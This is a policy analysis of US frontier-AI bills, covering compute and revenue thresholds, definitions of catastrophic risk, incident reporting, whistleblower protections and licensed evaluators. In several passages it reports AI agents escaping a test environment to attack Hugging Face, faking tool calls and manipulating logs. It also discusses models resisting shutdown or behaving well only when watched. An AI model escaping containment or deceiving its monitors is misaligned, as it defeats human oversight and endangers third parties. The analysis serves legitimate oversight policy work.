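These few cases come from different periods, and party control and public pressure shaped all of them, so they can't settle which powers an AI committee needs. Authority over bills still made the clearest difference. The atomic energy and homeland security committees had it and produced major laws. The deficit committee had it too, but the authority achieved nothing because the members could not agree. The China committee lacked that authority but had subpoena power, which strengthened its investigations. Its TikTok bill got through because Energy and Commerce, a standing committee, was willing to approve it quickly.

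An AI committee like the one Luján and Van Hollen describe would be in the same position as the China committee. It could investigate the companies, if Congress gave it subpoena power, and it could draft a bill that both parties supported. The FRONTIER Act or its successor would still go to Energy and Commerce in the House, and a Senate bill on frontier models would most likely go to Cantwell's Commerce Committee. Jeffries has the votes to change that in the House by giving a select committee authority over one AI package, as the House did in 2002, but he would have to do so over the objections of some of the chairs now lobbying against any panel.

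## Which developers would be covered and what counts as catastrophic risk

Sponsors of frontier AI bills want to cover the few companies at the frontier without burdening thousands of smaller ones. The bills measure companies by their computing power, money or both, and the choice can change what a company has to do. For example, a company that has spent billions of dollars on AI and earned almost nothing would have few obligations under the FRONTIER Act, but Anthropic's proposal would treat it like any other large developer.

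### How the bills measure a developer

The most common test for which developers are covered is how much compute they use to train a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies, traces the high compute thresholds in American bills to an executive order by President Biden. European thresholds are lower, and regulators there can also designate a smaller model as risky.

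The U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would cover any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its developer earns or spends. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it isn't limited to general-purpose models, so even a weather-forecasting system trained with that much compute would need government testing.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) sets its thresholds in dollars. It would apply to systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company would be covered only if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The test includes companies that operate products built on such a system, so a software firm could qualify without having trained a model.

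Anthropic has not published its draft bill, and Baker Botts bases its description of the coverage test on a framework the company released in June. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets the computing threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the level in the House and Senate bills. To be covered, a developer must also have either AI revenue above $500 million a year or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion.

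| Proposal | Training compute or cost | Revenue | AI spending | Who could change the test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations | None for basic duties; more than $50 million or $5 billion over three years for the higher tiers | None for basic duties; at least $1 billion or $10 billion over three years for the higher tiers | Commerce Department, upward only | U.S. House of Representatives |
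| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million at cloud prices | At least $500 million from the system in the previous year | None | Homeland Security, every year | U.S. House of Representatives |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10^26 operations | None | None | Energy Department, if Congress enacts its approval | U.S. Senate |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 operations | More than $500 million a year, or the spending test | More than $1 billion a year, or the revenue test | Not specified | Anthropic |

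### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act defines a "frontier developer" as any entity that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. This is the lowest tier, and it has no financial test.

The developer then moves to a higher tier if it meets both of that tier's financial tests. The tests cover the previous 36 months, and the developer has to apply them again on the first day of every month. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in gross revenue and at least $1 billion in AI-related spending. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the same amounts. Each tier also carries the duties of the tiers below it.

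Four invented companies show how this works. None has a parent company, and each earned and spent its money evenly over three years.

| Developer | Largest training run | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Tier | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 4 × 10^25 operations | $3 billion | $3.6 billion | None | None |
| Birch | 3 × 10^26 operations | $15 million | $6 billion | Frontier developer | Publish a report on each new model it releases; report critical safety incidents |
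| Maple | 3 × 10^26 operations | $900 million | $4.5 billion | Large | Birch's duties, plus a published safety framework, a yearly audit, registration and regular reports on the risks of internal use |
| Oak | 10^27 operations | $30 billion | $45 billion | Very large | Maple's duties, plus continuing assessment by an IVO |

The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June attached its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Developers with less revenue would have been exempt from those duties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, called this the "Ilya loophole" after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence had by the commentary's account reached a value of $32 billion with about 320 words on its website. The commentary praises the FRONTIER Act for closing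 the loophole, because a developer would owe the basic duties as soon as it crosses the compute threshold.

The bill only partly closes this gap. Birch has spent six times the minimum for a large developer but fails the revenue test, so it doesn't need a safety framework or an audit. It has to publish reports only if it deploys a model, which the bill defines as making the model available to outsiders for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. Birch could therefore train stronger models for years without releasing any of them or publishing a report. It would still have to report a loss of control, and the Commerce Department could order it to stop using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

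Anthropic's test would cover Birch, which spends $2 billion a year, and the other three. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover only Oak, assuming that Cedar's smaller training run cost less than $100 million. But the House bill would cover some developers that Anthropic's framework would exempt. For example, a research consortium with no revenue would be a frontier developer under the bill if it spent $300 million on one model above 10^26 operations.

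Birch's position would also change if it had a rich parent company. The FRONTIER Act adds in affiliates' revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI, so a laboratory with no customers could reach the top tier through its owner's sales. However, the bill defines affiliates by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a laboratory that its parent owns directly. This looks like a drafting slip that the sponsors could fix in a few words, but until they do, a company could use it to argue that it belongs in a lower tier.

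Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill covers only a "handful of companies" and spares startups. That is true of the top tier, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* puts at roughly five companies, but the bottom tier could grow much larger as computing gets cheaper.

### Whether the thresholds would last

Training compute is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.25 × 10^25 after three years, well below the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and would fall below Anthropic's after four. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a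 bigger one, and the House bill doesn't expressly count the computation used for the bigger model.

Anthropic accepts that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later. Such a threshold would track danger more closely, but someone would have to test each model to determine whether the law applied to it, and a developer could test poorly to avoid finding out that it did. The usual response is to keep the simpler compute threshold and let a regulator revise it as the technology changes.

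The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary of commerce for AI security, a new post that the bill creates, raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them. Lowering a threshold would take another act of Congress. This limit is hard to reconcile with the bill's own criteria, under which the under secretary is supposed to choose thresholds that include every developer whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of gains in algorithmic efficiency. Those gains are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the review that the bill requires at least every two years would cover only whether an increase is warranted.

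One argument for this limit is that it stops an agency from extending the law to startups that Congress meant to leave alone. Another is that an ordinary commercial model may one day reach 10^26 operations if computing keeps getting cheaper. But a threshold that is too low makes some harmless companies publish reports and disclose incidents, while one that is too high could let a dangerous model escape even those duties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* asks the sponsors to reverse the provision so that the under secretary can lower the compute threshold, which seems the better choice if the regulator can have only one of the two powers.

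The other bills have different procedures for revising their definitions. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the energy secretary could propose a broader or narrower definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution of approval, which is as hard as passing a bill. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Department of Homeland Security to update its definitions within 90 days and then every year, considering both the systems' capabilities and the burden on small businesses. Annual updates would matter more for that bill because it would gradually cover fewer models as cloud prices fell. A training run that costs $150 million today would no longer qualify if prices fell by half.

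### What counts as catastrophic risk

Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, a danger counts as a catastrophic risk only if it meets every part of a long definition.

The harm must first be large enough, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Trahan's summary gives the number of people as "50+", but exactly 50 would not be enough under the bill text. Property can be intangible, which may include valuable data, but a fall in the value of shares does not count.

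The harm must also arise from a single incident, and the developer must materially contribute to it by developing, storing, using or deploying the model. A minor role would not be enough, such as when a terrorist uses a chatbot only to correct the spelling in an attack plan.

Finally, the model must do one of three things:

- It gives help that isn't publicly available with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
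- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition would cover a case in which a model explains how to make a virus spread more easily, using a method that no public source describes, and a group releases the virus and kills 200 people. It would not cover the same attack if the instructions were already available in scientific journals.

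The definition requires a risk to be foreseeable and material, and can apply before anyone has died. The Hugging Face breach caused far less than $1 billion in damage, but an assessor could still treat it as evidence that a more capable model might escape and cause much more.

Many serious harms fall outside:

- A medical chatbot recommends wrong doses, and 300 patients die over two years. The deaths come from separate conversations, and the chatbot did none of the three listed things.
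- Criminals use a model in 400 separate frauds that cost their victims $5 million each. The total is $2 billion, but no single fraud comes near the minimum, and people directed each one.
- A faulty trading system wipes $500 billion off the stock market. The loss is in the value of shares.
- AI puts millions of people out of work, or floods an election with convincing lies. Neither is an injury or damage to property.
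- A federal agency uses a model in a lawful operation that kills more than 50 people. The bill excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

The bill doesn't define a "single incident", which makes some cases hard to classify. If an escaped model stole small sums from thousands of bank accounts over a year, the thefts could count as a catastrophe only if they were treated as one incident. It is also unclear whether sales that businesses lose during an outage count as a loss of property.

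A narrow definition of catastrophic risk is easier to defend where it gives the government power to shut a product down. Other laws already deal with medical devices, fraud and stock trading, and the FRONTIER Act would leave generally applicable laws in place. But readers of an IVO's report would need to know that, under a narrow definition, the IVO could find a developer's catastrophic-risk controls adequate while the developer's products were doing widespread damage of another kind.

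CSIS finds that American bills generally define catastrophic risk with minimums of 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage, while the European Union also covers social harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The U.S. Senate bill is closer to the European approach. It has no minimum number of casualties, and the "adverse AI incidents" the Energy Department would test for include significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. That breadth is less of a problem because the bill's main purpose is to collect evidence for Congress. But testing a single model for its effect on labor markets would still be very difficult, since the effect depends on how thousands of employers use it.

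Anthropic's draft has similar minimums but a shorter list of causes. Baker Botts reports that the government could block a model only over a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from the developer's control. It apparently could not block a model for helping someone build a chemical weapon.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The IVO that assesses a very large developer also needs a standard for acceptable risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer's safeguards must be good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The comparison must account for the likelihood and size of both the benefits and the harms.

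In its simplest form, this is a comparison of expected values. The assessor multiplies the value of each possible benefit by its probability and adds up the results. They then do the same for each possible catastrophe, allowing for the safeguards, and check which total is larger.

Suppose a model will probably bring society $15 billion in benefits, and its one serious danger is helping someone cause a pandemic that kills a million people. If each life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure federal agencies use in cost-benefit analysis, the pandemic would cost $10 trillion. If the chance of that happening is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 1 in 500 the expected loss is $20 billion and it fails.

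Assessors currently have no way to test which of those two probabilities is right. Testers can measure whether a model gives useful advice about viruses, but they can't observe how many people would try to use that advice or how many would succeed in a real laboratory. No AI model has caused such a pandemic, so there are no past cases to count either.

The benefits are also uncertain, and the developer will know the most about them and have the strongest reason to exaggerate them. The bill doesn't specify whether an assessor should compare the new model with no model or with the one customers already have. That choice could decide the result, because a small improvement on an existing product brings much less benefit than the whole product.

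The standard also lets a more useful model be more dangerous. A developer that expects its model to cure several cancers could justify a larger chance of disaster than a developer of office software, although the people at risk may never use either product. And once the benefits outweigh the risks, the standard doesn't clearly require the developer to reduce the risks further. In the example with the 1 in 1,000 chance, the developer would meet the standard without buying a $10 million safeguard that halved the danger. The duty of care that senators discussed in September would address this better, since a company that refused such a cheap safeguard would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps.

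Still, some balancing is hard to avoid. A rule that allowed no catastrophic risk would probably ban every frontier model, including those that help defenders find security holes. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, usually by judgment rather than by calculating a single number, and IVOs could do the same. Each license applicant would have to describe its metrics and methods, and the under secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate, so the government could define the standard more precisely than the statute does.

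The comparison with medicine is limited because drug regulators have results from trials on patients. Two competent IVOs could examine the same model and disagree about whether it passes, without either making an obvious mistake. The standard is therefore more useful for making assessors explain their assumptions than for producing a reliable verdict.

### Internal use and AI systems that build AI

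A developer's most capable model usually runs inside the company before anyone else can use it, and the Hugging Face breach showed that such a model can cause harm outside the company. A law that applied only from release would not cover this period of internal use.

The FRONTIER Act covers much of developers' internal use of their models. A large developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides whether to use a model internally. It must also send the under secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. For very large developers, the IVO's assessment must include internal use. Emergency orders could apply to development and internal use at any frontier developer, including Birch, but the bill would not require Birch to send the regular risk summaries that might give the government early warning.

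The AI Kill Switch Act is weaker here. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presented the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face breach. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing, whereas the breach began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu could reply that the agents had left the test by the time they attacked Hugging Face, and that OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. That argument might work for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would not work for an unreleased model, which has no customers or revenue.

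The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require a developer to take part in the testing program once it took steps to start a training run above the threshold. The Energy Department could therefore demand the code and weights of models that the developer never meant to release. A developer that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day, but the bill's ban on noncompliant models would apply only to deployment outside the company.

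Recursive self-improvement makes internal use more important because, if AI systems do most of the work of designing their successors, capabilities could rise quickly while the models stay inside the company. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no separate rule for recursive self-improvement. A developer would have to assess it only if it created a catastrophic risk by one of the three listed routes, most likely a model evading control. The Senate bill would have the Energy Department report to Congress on models' ability to automate AI development and on options, including nationalization, for preventing or managing superintelligence.

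Anthropic's position also has a gap, since AI-accelerated AI development is one of the four catastrophic risks in the company's June framework (Quartz, 2026) but not one of the three grounds on which the draft bill would let the government block a model.

Trahan wants to add audits of recursive self-improvement to the FRONTIER Act, but the proposal still had no bill text in late November, Broadband Breakfast reported. The text will need to define what auditors measure, which could be the share of research that AI systems do without human direction or how quickly each model improves on the last. It will also need to specify which tier of developers must undergo the audits. If they apply only to large or very large developers, a company like Birch could use its models to build better ones, sell nothing, and never be audited.

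## Safety plans, public reports and incident reporting

The FRONTIER Act would mainly require a developer to write a safety plan and a report on each new model, and to give prompt notice when something goes wrong. These documents would constrain the developer only if it had to keep the promises it made in them, and if the definition of an incident covered the accidents that actually happen.

### The safety framework

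The U.S. House of Representatives text would require a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework for all its frontier models. Because of the words "comply with", a developer that broke a promise in its framework would be breaking federal law, even if nobody was hurt.

The framework would have to explain how the developer:

- sets the thresholds at which it considers a model capable of causing a catastrophe, and checks each model against them
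- uses the results to decide whether to release the model or use it internally
- brings in a third party to assess the risks and the safeguards
- protects unreleased model weights from theft and tampering
- identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- makes sure its own staff follow the framework
- draws on widely accepted standards and decides when to revise the framework

Suppose Maple, the hypothetical large developer with $900 million in revenue, promises to test whether each model can plan experiments with dangerous viruses, and to add safeguards and retest any model that does better than a graduate student. If Maple then released a high-scoring model without the second test, the Justice Department could sue. But Maple chose that threshold itself. If it had instead promised to act only when a model outperformed the world's best virologists, it could release any model that scored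 below that level without adding safeguards or retesting.

Maple is too small to need an IVO, so the main protection against weak promises would be regulation. The under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days from enactment to set minimum requirements for every item on the list, and would have to review them each year. These rules could make a vague plan more specific, but it is less clear whether they could set one danger threshold for all companies, because the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the rulemaking authority as "narrow".

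The bill also doesn't clearly require a developer's framework to meet the minimum requirements set by regulation. Trahan's summary describes those requirements as binding on developers, but the part of the bill that lists a framework's contents doesn't mention them, and the fines for a bad framework apply to violations of that part. A company could therefore argue that its framework only has to include what the bill lists, which Congress could prevent by adding one sentence.

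The deadlines are slow for a field that changes in months. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, the minimum requirements would be due by August 28 and Maple's framework by March 1, 2028. Maple would have to review the framework every year afterward. It could also weaken the framework at any time, as long as it published a justification within 30 days of a material change, so readers might learn about a lower standard up to a month after the company had started using it.

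The developer would also decide for itself whether to release a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects to this in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, because AI companies have a strong incentive to release risky systems. The government could stop a release only through an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk. A model that narrowly failed Maple's own tests would probably not meet that standard, so Maple's framework would be the only rule against releasing it.

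### The report on each new model

Every frontier developer, including the smallest, would have to publish a transparency report when it released a new or substantially modified frontier model. Much of the report would be routine product information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. The more important part would cover the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, and the extent to which third parties were involved.

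The risk assessment part of the report could be empty for developers in the lowest tier. The report must cover assessments that the developer conducted under its safety framework, but only large developers need a framework. Birch, the invented company that has spent $6 billion and earned almost nothing, could release a very capable model with a report that lists the model's languages and the company's contact details but contains no risk assessment. The bill would be stronger if it required at least one assessment from everyone who releases a frontier model.

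A developer could not knowingly make an inaccurate statement in the report or convey a false impression, though reasonable statements made in good faith would be exempt. It could postpone publishing the report if it released the model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, for example to an intelligence agency. The under secretary would still get the report when the model was released.

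Beyer, Lawler and Jacobs wrote the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. It would have the Federal Trade Commission set public reporting standards for models' training data and algorithms, according to ExecutiveGov. Those reports would help a publisher find out whether a company had trained on its books, but they would be of little use in judging whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

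### Redactions and registration

A developer could black out parts of its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or its "risk-prevention mechanisms". The last category is hard to do without, but developers could easily abuse it. If Maple described exactly how its filter recognizes questions about nerve agents, people would use the description to get around it, but without that description outside researchers could not judge whether the filter worked.

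Under the bill, the developer would have to give the under secretary an unredacted copy, tell readers what kind of material it had removed and why, and keep the removed text for at least five years. For IVO reports, the bill would limit redactions to what is reasonably necessary and let the attorney general ask for a review of any that seem too broad. It has no such limit or review for frameworks and transparency reports, although the under secretary could write standards for how developers justify their redactions.

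Large developers would also have to register with the Commerce Department before they could develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. A privately held company would name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold would be 50 percent. The developer would only have to file the statement and pay a fee, and the under secretary could not refuse the registration as they could a license. The department would publish a list of registered companies. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* proposes that the list also include the lowest tier, which would at least make the government aware of companies like Birch.

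### What the other proposals would require

| Proposal | What would bind the developer | Who would set the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Its own published framework | Congress lists the topics, and Commerce writes the requirements |
| SAFE AI Act outline | A safety framework, backed by civil penalties | Depends on the forthcoming text |
| Klobuchar's proposal | A duty to take reasonable steps against harm | Undecided in September |
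| Anthropic's draft | Published safety plans, with testing and public reports | Not reported |
| Cantwell's framework | Federal safety standards | NIST |

Klobuchar's approach differs most from the House bill. KFGO's *Amy Klobuchar pushing bipartisan AI safety bill* (2026) reported that developers would have to assess and report serious risks and take steps to prevent harm. A general duty like this would apply regardless of what a company had written in its plan. Maple's promise to act only on a model better than the best virologists would meet the FRONTIER Act's "comply with" requirement, but the commerce secretary could still find the promise unreasonable.

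The disadvantage is that companies would not know in advance what counted as reasonable care. Reuters could not determine what the negotiators meant by "reasonable" (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). A bill could combine the two approaches by requiring a published framework and treating it as evidence, but not proof, that the company had taken reasonable care.

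Anthropic's draft would require developers to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and report on new models, according to Baker Botts. The company's June proposal also included security programs and regular risk reports, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Neither account mentions a duty to follow the published plan. If the draft has no such duty, it would be weaker than the FRONTIER Act on this point, since a company could violate its own plan and still comply with the law.

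Cantwell's October framework would give companies less discretion. NIST would write standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, and developers would have to disclose material safety and security risks, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The framework has no legislative text yet, but as the likely next Commerce chair, Cantwell would be well placed to turn it into a bill.

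### What counts as an incident

| Proposal | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Are Congress and the public told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft or alteration; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control; deception that gets around the developer's controls and shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Under secretary of commerce; law enforcement in the 24-hour cases | Congress gets anonymized totals once a year; no notice to the public |
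| Trahan's revision | Adds near misses, deception of developers, and incidents the company should have known about | Awaits bill text | Awaits bill text | Awaits bill text |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Resisting shutdown; unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million; hiding from monitoring; pursuing an unintended goal | 15 days | Department of Homeland Security | Congress hears only after an emergency order; no notice to the public |
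| Anthropic's June framework | Theft or malicious alteration of weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; deception, as in the FRONTIER Act | Not reported for the draft bill | Commerce Department, under the draft bill | Not reported for the draft bill |

State laws already use both of the House deadlines for reporting incidents. California gives developers 15 days, or 24 hours when a threat is imminent, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours, according to CSIS. The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June had a 15-day limit, which the sponsors cut to 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act.

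The shorter deadline of three days is better, even though a company often won't understand an accident by then, because the FRONTIER Act lets developers amend their reports and a government that learns of escaped agents two weeks later can do little to contain them. A report would only have to give the date, explain why the event qualifies and state whether it involved internal use, unless the under secretary required more by regulation.

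Getting more than that could be difficult because, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out, the bill gives the under secretary no power to subpoena documents or investigate. The commentary compares this with aviation, where pilots can report near misses confidentially and a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates crashes with subpoena power. The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security issue subpoenas and conduct investigations, including abroad.

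Neither bill clearly requires companies to preserve evidence as soon as an incident happens. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the Kill Switch Act, the duty to preserve weights and system records begins only after the department issues an emergency order. A company could delete the logs of a smaller incident before anyone asked for them, even though Lieu's office wrote in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill* that the Act would preserve forensic records so that people learn from failures. The FRONTIER Act has no rule on keeping incident logs.

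Trahan's near-miss provision would extend reporting to failures that caused no damage. Suppose an agent tries to leave its test environment and a firewall stops it. The developer has not lost control, so the bill as introduced would probably not require a report. It would be useful to know about ten such attempts across four companies, especially if each company thought its own were isolated.

The number of reports would be a poor measure of safety, though. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warns that a developer could reduce escapes by training a model not to attempt them, or could accidentally train it to attempt them only when nobody is watching. The two outcomes would look the same in the government's statistics. Companies that monitor their models well would also report more incidents than companies that don't check for them.

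### Applying the definitions to the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI realized on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. If the bills had been in force, their definitions would have led to quite different results.

The FRONTIER Act would very likely have required OpenAI to file a report by July 23. Developers would have 72 hours to report once they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and OpenAI appears to have known enough on July 20. The clearest ground for reporting is loss of control, which the bill covers even when it causes no deaths or damage.

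The bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company could argue that it never lost control of agents it could have switched off at any moment, though that argument is weak when the company didn't know what the agents were doing. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reads the bill as covering any escape from a test environment, but asks the sponsors to write that reading into the definition.

The deception trigger might also apply. The House members wrote in their letter that the agents had faked tool calls and manipulated log files, according to ExecutiveGov. The bill excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI had designed this evaluation to elicit hacking. The government would also need to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, and experts could disagree about that.

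Trahan's revision might have made the deadline earlier. If OpenAI should have recognized its own agents when Hugging Face disclosed the incident on July 16, the report would have been due on July 19, a day before the company recognized them. A company can't report an incident it doesn't know about, so the rule would work by penalizing poor monitoring. It would also lead to disputes over what a careful company would have noticed, and the final text will need to explain how to decide them.

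The AI Kill Switch Act is the hardest to apply, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or provoking it to misbehave, to find its weaknesses. In *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, Tom's Hardware concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the bill's emergency power. The bill's reporting requirement uses the same definition, so OpenAI might not have had to report the event either.

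Some of the bill's wording could support Lieu's reading. It defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of such an environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the evaluation was still running when the agents broke in. Even under Lieu's reading, the report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after OpenAI told the public.

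An exclusion for testing is useful because developers provoke dangerous behavior every day to learn how to prevent it. Requiring a report on every successful test would overwhelm Homeland Security and might discourage companies from testing hard. The sponsors could still avoid both problems if they excluded only behavior that stays inside the test environment. The Hugging Face breach would then be a covered incident from the moment the agents left that environment.

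Anthropic's framework would not treat the breach or the three break-ins by Anthropic's own models as loss of control, because nobody died or was injured. OpenAI would have had to file a report only if the faked logs met the test for deception. Anthropic published the framework in June, before any of these incidents became public. California's law has the same injury requirement. Cantwell's framework, written in October after the incidents became public, would cover loss of control over autonomous agents without requiring injury, according to MeriTalk's description.

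None of the bills would have required OpenAI to tell the public about the incident. The FRONTIER Act would send the company's report to the under secretary through a confidential channel, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive it. Congress would get anonymized totals, starting by January 1, 2028, and might not be able to tell which company had been involved. There are good reasons to keep the details of a security hole secret until someone has fixed it, but they don't justify permanently hiding the fact that an incident took place. The sponsors could require a short public notice once the danger had passed.

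### Protection for employees who speak up

An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company has ignored its safety plan or failed to report an incident. The June discussion draft protected whistleblowers throughout the AI industry, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, but the FRONTIER Act dropped those protections.

The bill would let any member of the public, including employees, confidentially report a critical safety incident to the under secretary. Had the bill been law, Hugging Face could have reported the attack on it on July 16, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The under secretary would have to review reports from developers but could choose whether to review others. As ARI points out, the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

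The channel would not cover an engineer who discovered that Maple had skipped its virus tests, because a skipped test violates the framework but isn't a critical safety incident. If she told the under secretary anyway and Maple fired her, the FRONTIER Act's reporting rules would not protect her job.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes restoring the June language as a four-line amendment. The drafting may be that easy, but the procedure could be harder. The House sent Obernolte's separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act (H.R. 3460), which Lieu cosponsors, to the Education and Workforce Committee because it concerns employment. Adding similar protections to the FRONTIER Act could give that committee jurisdiction over part of the bill, after the sponsors had split up the June draft to involve fewer committees.

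H.R. 3460 would prohibit companies from retaliating against workers who report AI security flaws, violations of federal law or serious dangers to public safety. A worker who lost a job could complain to the Labor Department and, if it didn't decide in time, go to federal court. The bill would complement the FRONTIER Act, which would make breaking a safety framework a violation of federal law that workers could report without retaliation. But H.R. 3460 has been in committee since May 2025 without a markup, Broadband Breakfast reports. A larger package from Lieu and Obernolte, H.R. 8516, also includes support for AI whistleblowers and has not had a markup either.

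According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft would protect whistleblowers, which makes it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in this respect. California's law also protects them. Trahan's summary of the introduced bill lists that law among the targets of the bill's preemption clause, and it is unclear whether California's whistleblower provisions would remain in force. If they didn't, employees in California could have less protection than they do now.

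## How private evaluators would be licensed, hired and given access

Employees who report a skipped test may lose their jobs, so whistleblowers can't be the only check on a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on the auditors and IVOs that developers would have to hire. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that third-party auditing already appealed to both big AI developers and safety advocates, according to Saxena. It is harder to agree on who should choose the evaluators and how much they should see.

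The sponsors' June discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives would have had a licensed IVO both audit a developer's compliance with the law and judge whether its safeguards were good enough. The FRONTIER Act separates the two jobs, so audits could start before the government had licensed anyone, but no official would vet the auditors.

### The yearly audit

The auditor of Maple, the hypothetical large developer, would identify which models had beaten a graduate student at planning virus experiments and check that Maple had retested each one before release, as it had promised. If Maple had skipped a retest, the auditor would report the lapse, the company's reasons for it and any recommendations for preventing another. The auditor would also examine whether Maple had put senior staff in charge of the framework and given them enough authority.

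The House text of the FRONTIER Act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that had hired such experts before could qualify. Maple would choose and pay the firm, but could not make the fee depend on the result. The bill bans financial interests between them but doesn't define the term. The ban clearly rules out owning shares, but it might not stop the auditor from also selling Maple consulting services.

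The first audit could be close to useless. If the bill were signed on March 1, 2027, Maple would have to hire an auditor by March 1, 2028, the day its framework is due. An auditor who started then would have almost no record of compliance to examine. The bill also sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

Maple would have 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It would send the redacted copy to the under secretary of commerce for AI security, the US attorney general and any state attorneys general who had opted in. It would have to keep the full report for as long as it had a frontier model on the market, plus five years.

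The bill is unclear about which officials could read that full report. The audit provisions entitle the under secretary and the attorney general only to a redacted version, even on request, but the general rule on redactions would require Maple to send the under secretary the unredacted text of anything it published. The attorney general, who would decide whether to sue Maple for breaking its framework, would not receive the unredacted text and might have to file the suit before seeing the most important pages.

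### The continuing assessment

Oak, the invented company with $30 billion in revenue, would need an auditor and an IVO. The IVO would examine the company's governance, monitoring, framework and safeguards. If Oak had copied Maple's graduate-student benchmark, the IVO could recommend a stricter one.

| | Yearly audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Large and very large | Very large |
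| Main question | Did the developer follow its framework? | Are the framework and safeguards adequate? |
| Who may do it | A competent third party, with no license | A private body with a federal license |
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer | The developer, from the licensed IVOs |
| Frequency | Every year | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| First recipient of the report | The developer | The developer and the under secretary, at the same time |
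| What the public gets | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report |
| Duty to refer an imminent danger | None | Within 72 hours, to the commerce secretary |

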